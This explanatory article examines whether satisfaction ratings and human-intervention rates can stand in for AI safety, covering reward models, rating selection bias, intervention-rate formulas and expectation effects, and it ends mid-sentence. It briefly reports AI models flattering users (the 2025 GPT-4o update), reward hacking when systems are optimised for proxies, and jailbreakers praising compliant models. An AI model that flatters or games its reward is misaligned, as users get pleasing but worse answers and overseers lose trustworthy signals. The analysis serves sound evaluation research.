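# User satisfaction and human-intervention rates as proxies for safety in deployed AI systems

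## What satisfaction ratings and intervention rates measure, and what they stand in for

Companies measure user satisfaction and human-intervention rates for AI systems in daily use. Satisfaction includes what users report, through a thumbs-up or a survey score, and what the company infers from their behaviour, such as whether they come back the next day. An intervention rate is the number of times a person stops, corrects, refuses or takes over what the system is doing per unit of use, such as a conversation turn, session, task or mile driven. Both measures cost little to collect and provide a lot of data from the first day of a release. Companies and researchers sometimes treat them as evidence that a system is accurate or safe. When used this way, each is a proxy, meaning a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to observe.

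### What the operator can see

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company looks at these signals, along with usage patterns, when it tries out a new version. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as a sign that the product is useful. A business that uses a similar assistant for customer service can also measure the share of conversations that end in a handover to staff.

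Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so users have more to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that users must approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval. They can refuse an action when asked to approve it, or interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's researchers counted interruptions per turn, the agent's own pauses to ask a question and, for the company's staff, interventions per session. Anthropic says its customer dashboard shows how often developers accept the agent's suggestions, how many lines of code they accept, and how many people use the tool each day. Users can also rate how the session is going in a one-question survey. According to Anthropic's documentation, the survey stores only the rating, so the company receives a bad score without a record of the work that led to it.

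Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, and implicit feedback is behaviour interpreted as a rating. Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. *BoRP* (2026), a paper on estimating satisfaction automatically, points out that a long session can mean the user was absorbed or confused. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studies the prompts that developers write, similarly criticises return visits as a signal because they reveal dissatisfaction late and don't show its cause.

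Operators collect this data partly because they find the alternatives disappointing. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, 17 participants gathered user feedback continuously, through methods ranging from thumbs buttons to users' screenshots of frustrating moments. Practitioners also commonly used automated metrics from older machine learning, but described them as often "bordering on useless".

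### How ratings enter training and release decisions

Companies also train models on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score that reflects human preferences, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning combines signals of whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights given to these signals affect the result as much as the choice of signals does, because putting more weight on what users like reduces the influence of the others.

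No company can ask a person to judge every response in a large training run. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgment. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give each response a score *r* such that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formulation,

$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

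Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88% of judgments should favour A. Training then raises predicted ratings, which are estimates of people's actual ratings. The actual ratings are themselves a proxy for whatever the company hoped they would indicate.

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the versions themselves. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users once a candidate has passed its safety checks. Randomisation makes the comparison fair but does not determine which outcomes are measured. A test that records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and visits can firmly establish that users prefer the new version without showing whether its answers are true.

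### Satisfaction, accuracy and safety come apart

Satisfaction is how pleased the user is. Accuracy is whether what the system says or does is correct. Safety is whether the system avoids harming its users or others, including harm that nobody notices at the time. A system that does well on one of these often does well on the others, which is why the proxies are tempting.

User satisfaction, accuracy and safety need not coincide. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep part of the deposit for a broken window, and the assistant correctly answers yes and gets a thumbs-down. The wrong answer would probably have earned a thumbs-up, at least until a court ruled against the tenant. If the landlord then asks for questions to put to new applicants, and the assistant's list happens to screen out families with children, the landlord is delighted, but the harm falls on people who never saw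 the conversation. An answer can also be accurate but unsafe, such as a correct address given to a stalker, or wrong but harmless, such as an incorrect release date for a film.

An accuracy score also counts harmless and dangerous errors alike. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk if acting on them could plausibly lead to real harm, delay or serious mismanagement. When the researchers replaced a single lookup of reference articles with a procedure that searches and reasons in several steps, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3% of answers. "Dangerous overconfidence", a high-risk wrong answer that a model gives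 consistently when asked repeatedly, rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk rose from 40% to about 47%.

These shifts are small and come from a small set of questions, and they don't show that accuracy and safety are unrelated. In another condition, the models received short explanations that clinicians had written with the correct answer in mind. Accuracy rose from 73.5% without any supplied material to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. How well a gain in accuracy indicates a gain in safety seems to depend on what produced the gain in accuracy.

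### Why operators fall back on proxies

Safety is hard to assess by measuring harm directly, partly because serious harm is rare. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A trial with 20,000 conversations per version should then produce about two harmful ones under the old version and about four under a version twice as dangerous. A difference that small often arises by chance. Data on agents also suggest that harm is rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message), Anthropic classed 0.8% as irreversible, and most irreversible actions presumably harm nobody.

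Harm also clusters on certain questions. Wind and colleagues found that on the 15 worst of their 200 questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer when answering without supplied material. A modest random sample of a system's traffic can easily miss such a cluster.

Even a large sample would miss some harms, because they happen later or affect people other than the user. A developer may accept code today with a security hole that no one exploits for a year. The family that the landlord's questions turned away cannot submit a rating.

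Human review would catch part of this, but it is slow. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), which tests safety checks on AI systems that research and write reports, human reviewers needed about 57 seconds to assess one report. Reviewing a million reports at that rate would take nearly 16,000 hours, and a minute's reading would not reveal harm that appears a year later. *BoRP* argues more generally that manual evaluation cannot reach the sample sizes that A/B testing requires. Thumbs ratings, visit counts and interruption counts can reach those sizes without reviewers reading anything.

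### Intervention rate as a proposed safety measure

Nobody needs to infer from company habits that intervention rates have acquired this role, because the research literature proposes it outright. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, has a heading "Safety and compliance" with two measures under it: the policy violation rate and the human intervention rate. Xu defines the latter as how often a supervisor "must step in", by manual approval, correction or rollback. For *N* tasks, the formulas are

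$$\text{ViolationRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \qquad \text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

$$\text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

Here *q* is 1 if the task had a policy violation and 0 otherwise, *h* is 1 if a person intervened in the task and 0 otherwise, *H* is the number of interventions in the task, and *T* is the number of steps the agent took.

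The two intervention formulas can lead to different comparisons between agents. Two agents might each attempt ten tasks of 20 steps. The first needs six interventions, all in one task, and the second needs one intervention in each of six tasks. Both score 0.03 interventions per step, but the share of tasks with an intervention is 10% for the first agent and 60% for the second. The per-step rate also depends on how an agent divides its work. If an agent splits the same work into twice as many steps and needs the same number of interventions, its per-step rate halves even though it is no safer.

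The word "must" creates a larger difficulty, because the formulas count the times a person did step in and omit the times someone should have and didn't. They also count approvals as interventions. With Claude Code on its default settings, where the user approves every action, practically every task would register an intervention, however well the agent behaved.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, also lists human intervention rate among "AI safety metrics", alongside compliance with constraints, severity of harm, risk and policy violations. It takes the formulas from Xu's survey, so the two surveys are not independent endorsements. Neither survey offers data linking the measure to harm where it defines the measure.

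*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and AI agents working together, uses the same name for something more modest. It defines human intervention rate as the share of steps that humans contribute, and calls it "a descriptive cost/intensity metric". It has separate measures for safety. One checks whether the final state breaks any rule, and another checks every action along the way, so an unsafe step counts even when everything ends well. Measuring safety separately seems sounder, because a low intervention rate is equally consistent with an agent that needs no help and one that nobody is watching.

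### Three tests of a proxy

Whether a proxy is any good depends on what someone wants to do with it, and three uses call for three tests.

A proxy passes the **level test** if its level shows how much harm there is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can weaken people's own judgment and agency, reports that the positivity rate (the share of ratings that are positive) for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was 75.7% in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Nobody can work out from 75.7% how many of the rated answers harmed someone. The answers people disliked may all have been harmless, and the harmful ones may be among those they liked. Likewise, five interventions in a hundred tasks could mean that supervisors caught all five dangerous errors, or only five out of fifty. To pass, a proxy needs a known numerical relationship to harm, and establishing one requires measuring harm directly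 at least once.

A proxy passes the **ranking test** if it puts two versions of a system in the right order. This is a weaker requirement than measuring each version accurately, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still identifies the heavier of two people. *Who's in Charge?* relies on the same reasoning when it warns against comparing its positivity rates with rates from general traffic, because raters select themselves, but treats trends within the ratings as informative. This works as long as the bias stays the same, but a new version can change which users choose to rate.

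Intervention counts can also be a poor proxy for safety. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, an AI "guard" checks the research system's work and calls in a person when its confidence is low. The guard called for help less often when it used GPT-4o than when it used o4-mini. According to the paper, GPT-4o may have judged better, or it may have been wrong and too confident to flag it. The count can't be used to tell which. People overruled the guard in only one or two cases per run, but that is weak reassurance because they would not have seen its confident mistakes.

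The **optimisation test** is whether the proxy still tracks harm once the system is optimised for it. A link between ratings and safety seen in ordinary use holds for the behaviour the system has shown so far. Training pushes the system towards new behaviour that scores higher, and the easiest way to raise the score may have little to do with the score's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. A familiar example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update did well with users in its A/B test, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users in ways that raised safety concerns.

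A company can optimise for a metric without training a model on it, for example by releasing whichever of twenty candidates has the best thumbs-up ratings or by giving a product team a quarterly target for fewer handovers. Intervention rates are especially vulnerable to this because the operator controls how people can intervene. Having the agent ask fewer questions, putting the stop button two menus deep or adding a setting that approves actions in bulk will each lower the count, even if the agent makes the same mistakes.

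## Who leaves feedback and who stays silent

Most conversations with an AI assistant end without a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share that users do rate at between 0.5% and 5% in commercial products. Users who are annoyed or delighted have more reason to leave a rating than users who got roughly what they expected, so the ratings are unlikely to be a fair sample of all conversations. The low share would do little harm if users chose at random which conversations to rate.

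The chance that a user rates a conversation depends on how it went. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. This creates selection bias, because the positivity rate estimates quality only among rated conversations, which can be far from quality among all conversations.

### How an assistant that satisfies 80% of users scores 50%

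Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 80% of them. Satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4% of the time. The 8,000 good conversations produce 80 thumbs-up and the 2,000 bad ones produce 80 thumbs-down, so the positivity rate is 50%. A million conversations would produce about 8,000 of each, which would reduce the margin of error but leave the estimate near 50%.

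In general, let *S* be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, *u* the chance that a satisfied user rates, and *d* the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If everyone who rates does so honestly,

$$\text{positivity rate} = \frac{S\,u}{S\,u + (1-S)\,d} \qquad \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{S}{1-S} \times \frac{u}{d}$$

In the example, satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied ones four to one but are a quarter as likely to rate, so the two groups leave equal numbers of ratings. The company sees only the product of the two ratios. If that product rises, the company can't tell whether more users are satisfied or satisfied users have become more likely to rate.

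Now suppose the company gives the assistant a warmer tone. The answers are no better, but satisfied users feel more like thanking it and rate 2% of the time instead of 1%. Thumbs-up rise to 160 and thumbs-down stay at 80, so the positivity rate rises to 67%. If the warmer version also gave worse answers and satisfied only 70% of users, it would get 140 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 54%. That is still higher than the original version's 50%, so the proxy would fail the ranking test.

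An A/B test would not reveal the bias from who chooses to rate, because users assigned at random still decide whether to leave a rating, and the version they use can affect that decision.

### Weighting the ratings

If the company knew both response rates, it could undo the bias. A thumbs-up from a group that rates 1% of the time stands for 100 conversations, and a thumbs-down from a group that rates 4% of the time stands for 25. The 80 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 conversations and the 80 thumbs-down represent 2,000, which recovers the true 80%. This is inverse-probability weighting. With *N* conversations, *y* equal to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and *p* the chance that the user would rate that conversation, the estimate is

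$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rated}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

This kind of weighting is also used in recommender systems, where people mostly rate the films and songs they chose for themselves. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, used music data with two kinds of ratings: 15,400 users' ratings of songs they had picked, and a separate set of ratings for songs picked at random. They grouped the songs into artificial topics, trained models on the self-selected ratings, and tested them on the random ones. With 25 topics, weighting cut the average error of the predicted ratings from 1.30 to 0.83. The model's ranking of the topics hardly improved, rising from 0.746 to 0.751 on a measure with a maximum of 1. In this case, selection bias had distorted the level of the predictions much more than their order,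 but the same may not hold for two versions of a chatbot.

The researchers could check the correction against the songs picked at random. A company with only thumbs ratings has no such check, and it doesn't know the probabilities that go into the formula. To find out that satisfied users rate 1% of the time, it would have to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what it was trying to estimate.

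### Why rating counts cannot identify quality

Morandi and Viswanathan, of the networking company Cisco, tried to get around this problem with a statistical model. Their method groups conversations into topics by the similarity of their text, then counts the conversations (*n*), ratings (*m*) and thumbs-up (*y*) in each topic. It estimates the share of satisfied users in each topic, using data from other topics where ratings are few, and averages the estimates, weighted by each topic's share of traffic.

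Weighting by traffic fixes one kind of bias. If people rate coding conversations often and recipe conversations rarely, the raw average gives coding too much influence. It doesn't fix the bias within a topic, where annoyed users may rate more than happy ones. For each topic, the expected counts are

$$E[m] = n\,\big(S\,u + (1-S)\,d\big) \qquad E[y] = n\,S\,u$$

That leaves two equations with three unknowns, *S*, *u* and *d*, and many combinations fit the same counts equally well. The counts in the earlier example could have come from any of these assistants:

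| Conversations that satisfied the user | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 80 | 80 |

If the raters were honest, 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down show only that at least 80 users were satisfied and at least 80 were not. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2%. *Who's in Charge?* reports a positivity rate of 75.7% for Claude in October 2024, which is just as ambiguous. About 93% of conversations were satisfying if dissatisfied users were four times as likely to rate, but only about 44% if satisfied users were. The mix of people who rate Claude also changes over time, so any single correction factor is doubtful.

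### The Cisco simulation

To test their method, Morandi and Viswanathan needed to know the quality of every answer, so they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four model answers, each scored out of ten by GPT-4. They sampled 5,000 prompts, with 20,000 answers, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfying. The clustering found 18 topics. They dropped nearly half of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic, which left 10,232.

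They then hid the scores and simulated users who decide whether to rate. For each topic, the simulator drew a response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, and a multiplier between 1 and 10 that set the higher or equal rate for dissatisfied users. About 17% of the answers received a rating, a larger share than reported for real products. The table compares the main estimates. Each interval contains 95% of a model's probability.

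| Method | Estimated share of satisfying answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True share, by GPT-4's scores | 62.5% | |
| Raw positivity rate | 26.2% | |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 37.9% | |
| Model with the same two response rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83–86% |
| Model with separate response rates for each topic | 30.0% | 14–53% |
| The same model with prior knowledge of response rates | 54.8% | 38–72% |

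Inverse-probability weighting did poorly here because it used each topic's overall response rate and did not separate satisfied from dissatisfied users. The model that used one response rate for satisfied users and another for dissatisfied users kept both rates the same across topics. The simulated rates varied by topic, and the model overshot by 22 points, though its interval was very narrow. Letting the rates vary again left too many unknowns.

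The best estimate came from adding outside information to the model. The researchers assumed that satisfied users probably rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are probably about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a generous margin around both figures. The model's interval contained the true value in all 50 simulations, but the intervals were typically about 40 points wide, so a company could hardly use them to choose between two versions.

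The correction can also make the estimate worse. When simulated dissatisfied users were no more likely than satisfied ones to leave a rating, the raw positivity rate was off by 2.5 points, but the model with prior knowledge was off by 12.5 because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. In the simulations with stronger biases, the model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the raw rate's error reached 43.

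The simulation may also overstate how well the method works. The assumed response rate of 7% is the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulator drew the real rates, and a company would rarely guess so well. The paper proposes that companies base their guesses on dashboard figures, doubling the thumbs-up rate per conversation to get *u* and dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the multiplier. For the assistant in the earlier example, this gives 1.6% and 1, which fit the counts only if 50% of conversations were satisfying. Using the shortcut therefore amounts to assuming a satisfaction rate of 50%. The paper acknowledges this but argues that it matters little if true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, because the model treats the guesses as loose. That range excludes an assistant that satisfies 80% of its users.

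The paper also cites a real product with a positivity rate of 34% and a true quality of 83%. Both numbers come from an earlier filing that Morandi wrote with a colleague, and the paper calls the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it was calculated by a correction and not measured directly. The new study simulated the selection throughout and used GPT-4's scores in place of people's judgments. It leaves a test on a labelled production system to future work. It does show convincingly that counts alone can't settle the question, since that follows from the equations and not from the simulation.

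Even if ratings were perfectly weighted to represent silent users, they would measure only how satisfied users were. The landlord who was delighted with the discriminatory questions would still count as a satisfied user. Weighting can't show whether the system behaved safely, because neither the raters nor the silent users were in a position to judge that.

### Reading satisfaction from what users write next

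A user who never clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down may still write "no, that's wrong" or ask the same question again. Because people do this without being asked, researchers have tried to use follow-up messages as feedback from users who don't rate responses.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with various models. Of the 223 that remained after they removed non-English and offensive material, 77 contained feedback. They found 101 instances: 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 complaints with a correction, 13 complaints without one, and 9 cases of praise. They then used a language model to search the whole collection, and it found about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive. They find this unsurprising because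 correcting the assistant, unlike thanking it, helps the user get a better answer.

Follow-up messages therefore have their own selection bias, probably a stronger one than thumbs ratings have. Only about 334,000 of the million conversations continued after the first answer, so the other two thirds have no follow-up message. Those users may have left because the answer was perfect or because it was useless.

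Feedback is also hard to detect. On the hand-labelled conversations, the language model used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 58 of the 101 instances of feedback and wrongly flagged 76 other passages, though some of those were debatable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

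A company could still use a noisy detector of dissatisfaction if its error rates stayed constant. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 users are dissatisfied, and the detector catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 8,000. It reports 1,200 dissatisfied users. If a new version of the assistant leads unhappy users to complain more bluntly, the detector might catch 60% of them and report 1,600, even though the number of unhappy users hasn't changed.

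### Checking the inference against users' own reports

More elaborate systems try to estimate satisfaction itself. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation* (2024) presents SPUR, a method tested on assistants including Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A language model uses conversations labeled for satisfaction to derive rubrics for how satisfied and dissatisfied users write, then scores new conversations against them. The breakdown by rubric shows why a conversation scored badly. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) has a language model rate satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5, and combines this score with signs such as thanks or complaints in the user's next message. But the scoring criteria come from a benchmark of answer quality, so the score partly reflects the model's rating of the answer, which may differ from the user's.

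High accuracy can also be misleading in programs that predict user satisfaction. According to *CAUSE*, a study of assistants that carry out tasks such as bookings, the vast majority of users in the usual test sets are satisfied. If 90% of the users in a test set are satisfied, a program that always answers "satisfied" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the dissatisfied users.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested methods of detecting dissatisfaction against users' own reports. ChatGPT users marked the answers that dissatisfied them in 107 English conversations. Of the 824 messages in the data, 17.8% followed such an answer. The researchers measured the share of flagged messages that actually followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best method scored about 33%. GPT-5.1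 scored about 26% when it read only the user's message.

Dissatisfaction is hard to detect from what users write. One dissatisfied user wrote only "SHORTER". Another had asked for "10 more" ideas and followed up with "5 more", which looks like enthusiasm. A Japanese user who told the assistant it had the wrong television programme did not report being dissatisfied. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods in English but not in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples in those three languages were tiny. It is also unclear how much the user's reaction adds, because a small model scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's answer and 33.1% when given only the user's message.

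### What users think and don't write

Much of the difficulty may be that people don't express their reactions. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to work on everyday tasks they chose themselves with one of 20 language models. As they chatted, participants noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The model never saw these notes. The dataset has 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

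A language model classed 72.2% of the reactions as affirmation, 3.4% as partial satisfaction, and the remaining 24.4% as complaints about relevance, presentation or scope. These proportions describe only the reactions that participants recorded, and there were fewer notes than messages. Most of these private reactions were positive, whereas written feedback in the chat logs of Don-Yehiya and colleagues was overwhelmingly negative. The users and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect this pattern if satisfied people usually say nothing about it.

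Dissatisfied people often say nothing. In a study by Jin and colleagues, 57% of participants' messages extended or built on the earlier task, and only 2.9% tried to get the same thing done again. Participants mostly carried on this way whatever they had thought of the reply. A language model rated how well each message conveyed the user's reaction to the previous answer, and the average was 2.00 on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer the reactions from the conversation, including the next message where there was one. Their guesses averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the reactions people had written.

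Across the same conversations, the researchers found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the private notes and 450 in the messages. Even a perfect reading of the chat logs would miss more than half of what these participants disliked. That share could be higher or lower in ordinary use. The researchers note that writing down reactions may sharpen them. Paid participants with ten minutes per task may also put up with more than someone with a real deadline.

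Continued use is therefore a weak sign of satisfaction. A company that counts a follow-up request as success would record most of the disappointed participants as satisfied.

Two newer approaches look for evidence outside the text of the conversation. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked. Adding this data raised the accuracy of a reward model from 55% to 64%. That gain is modest for a method that requires users to leave their cameras on, and people who agree to that may not be typical. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) tests systems that use a person's earlier ratings and conversations to estimate what that person would think of a reply. Such systems could account for users who are habitually blunt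 or polite, but they have the least data on people who have never rated anything.

### What complaints and praise are about

Researchers disagree about how useful written feedback is once someone has found it. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without showing it the complaint. Training on the rewrites informed by complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

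In reply, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the judges were at fault. Using complaints from real conversations, they found that a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong language model to choose the better rewrite in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The exact numbers are uncertain because a model also decided whether a problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones. Agreement was good on artificial examples in which the researchers had planted the errors, and complaints also helped there.

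If they are right, a complaint can reveal a fault that an automated judge would miss, and replacing users with a model's score would lose that information. The number of complaints may still be a poor measure of quality. A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to filter the feedback classified only 47.9% of it as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest concerned personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Such feedback is useful within the conversation, but it is weak evidence that the assistant made a mistake.

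Liu and colleagues used an automated tool to score the toxicity of user messages in two collections of chats, and found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the assistant for going along with improper requests. In one of the collections, LMSYS, where many people come to test models, some users were attempting a jailbreak (getting a model to break its own safety rules) and praised the model to encourage it to continue. Such users are surely less common in an ordinary product, but a satisfaction score based on this praise would count a successful jailbreak as a good conversation.

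## How expectations change the rating of the same answer

Two users can honestly rate the same answer differently because one expected more. Richard Oliver, a marketing researcher, published the classic account of this in 1980. Under his expectation-disconfirmation theory, people form an expectation before they use a product, and they are more satisfied if their experience exceeds it and less satisfied if it falls short.

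A simple model shows how this can mislead a company. Let *q* be the quality that users perceive, *E* the quality they expected, and *b* the weight they give to the gap between the two:

$$\text{satisfaction} = q + b\,(q - E)$$

Suppose *b* is 1. If users expect a quality of 0.70 and a version has a quality of 0.80, it scores 0.90. The next version is better, at 0.85, but advertising has led users to expect 0.90, so it scores 0.80. Satisfaction falls even though the product has improved, so the rating fails the ranking test.

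Expectations can also push ratings the other way. Someone who has heard that an assistant is brilliant may read its answers more charitably. Psychologists call this assimilation, and call the opposite effect contrast. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, treat the two as competing predictions, but one model can hold both. Let *Q* be actual quality, and suppose perceived quality is pulled part of the way towards the expectation, so that *q* = (1 − *a*)*Q* + *aE*. Then

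$$\text{satisfaction} = (1+b)(1-a)\,Q + \big[a(1+b) - b\big]\,E$$

High expectations raise the rating when *a* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*) and lower it when *a* is smaller. When *b* is 1, the threshold is one half. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger, so experiments are needed to determine whether high expectations raise or lower the rating.

### Experiments from 2019 to 2023

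Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. It handled 20 emails and got 10 of them wrong. One version made eight false alarms and missed two requests, and the other made two false alarms and missed eight. The researchers analysed answers from 325 people, whose expectations of the two versions were about equal beforehand. Afterwards, people judged the version with more false alarms to be 13 percentage points more accurate, and were more willing to use it (5.65 against 5.12 out of 7). The researchers think this is because users can ignore a false highlight but have to enter a missed meeting by hand. If so, the ratings depended on how much trouble the errors caused users rather than on the number of errors.

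Some participants also saw a short introduction before they started: a gauge showing 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant worked, or a slider for its sensitivity. In a separate test, the gauge had lowered the accuracy people expected by about 12 points. Among people who used the version that missed more meetings, those who saw one of these introductions were more satisfied than those who saw none (4.43 against 3.86 out of 7). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison group had only 23 people and the introductions made no reliable difference to acceptance when the two versions were combined. Of the three introductions, the slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, and it may have worked by giving people a sense of control.

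Khadpe and colleagues got a clearer result by changing only a description. They hired customer-support workers to pose as a travel-booking chatbot, and told participants that it was modelled on, for example, a "toddler" or a "trained professional travel assistant". The workers didn't know which description each participant had read. In the main experiment, which had 140 participants, those who read a description suggesting low competence expected a usability of 2.41 out of 5, and those who read one suggesting high competence expected 3.10. After the chat, the low-competence description had the higher rating, at 4.02 against 3.58. Expectations were 0.69 points higher for the high-competence description but ratings were 0.44 points lower, which implies a *b* of about 0.64 in the simple model.

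On average, even people promised a competent assistant rated it above their expectations, though they were less pleasantly surprised than people promised less. But when Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 other people how likely they were to try the chatbot, descriptions of it as competent scored 2.95 out of 5 and descriptions of it as incompetent scored 1.50. A company that undersells its assistant may therefore get better ratings from fewer users.

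In the third experiment, ratings moved towards what people had been told to expect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 160 people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). All of them talked to the same model, GPT-3. People told it was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 4.59 for those told it had no motives and 3.81 for those told it was manipulative. They also rated its advice as more effective, at 4.52 compared with 3.65 and 3.58 respectively.

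Another 150 people used ELIZA, a much simpler program that follows hand-written rules. They rated its trustworthiness at about 2 regardless of what they had heard about its motives. They also strongly agreed that it often talked nonsense, so even people who expected good motives probably found little in its answers to interpret favorably.

The GPT-3 users all talked to the same system, but they got different answers because each person steered the conversation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a feedback loop between user and chatbot. When people came to see GPT-3 as manipulative, both they and the chatbot used more negative language as the chat went on. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore be due to replies that were actually worse.

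### Tests with newer models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with more recent models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, the strongest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. A web page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Participants then used the model to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

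Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who had read a deflated one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close, even though the first group had used weaker models on average. Their models were weaker because the strongest model in a family can't be given an inflated description and the weakest can't be given a deflated one. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

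Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's opinion of the model during the session were related to how far it met their expectations, but not detectably to the quality of the work. An increase of one standard deviation in how far the model met expectations was associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation in people's opinion of it. They conclude that user ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

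The experiment makes a good case that the effect of descriptions lasts beyond the first few minutes of use, but it doesn't show that quality is unimportant to users. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human judges, who also agreed only weakly with one another. Such noise can hide a real relationship. The analysis also concerns changes of opinion, and someone who expects good work and gets it has no reason to change theirs.

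Descriptions also changed behaviour. On the acronym task, people with inflated expectations sent more messages, and the messages were shorter and closer together. A company that interprets rapid follow-ups as dissatisfaction would record more dissatisfaction for the same model, so expectations affect implicit feedback too.

Other recent results vary in strength and direction:

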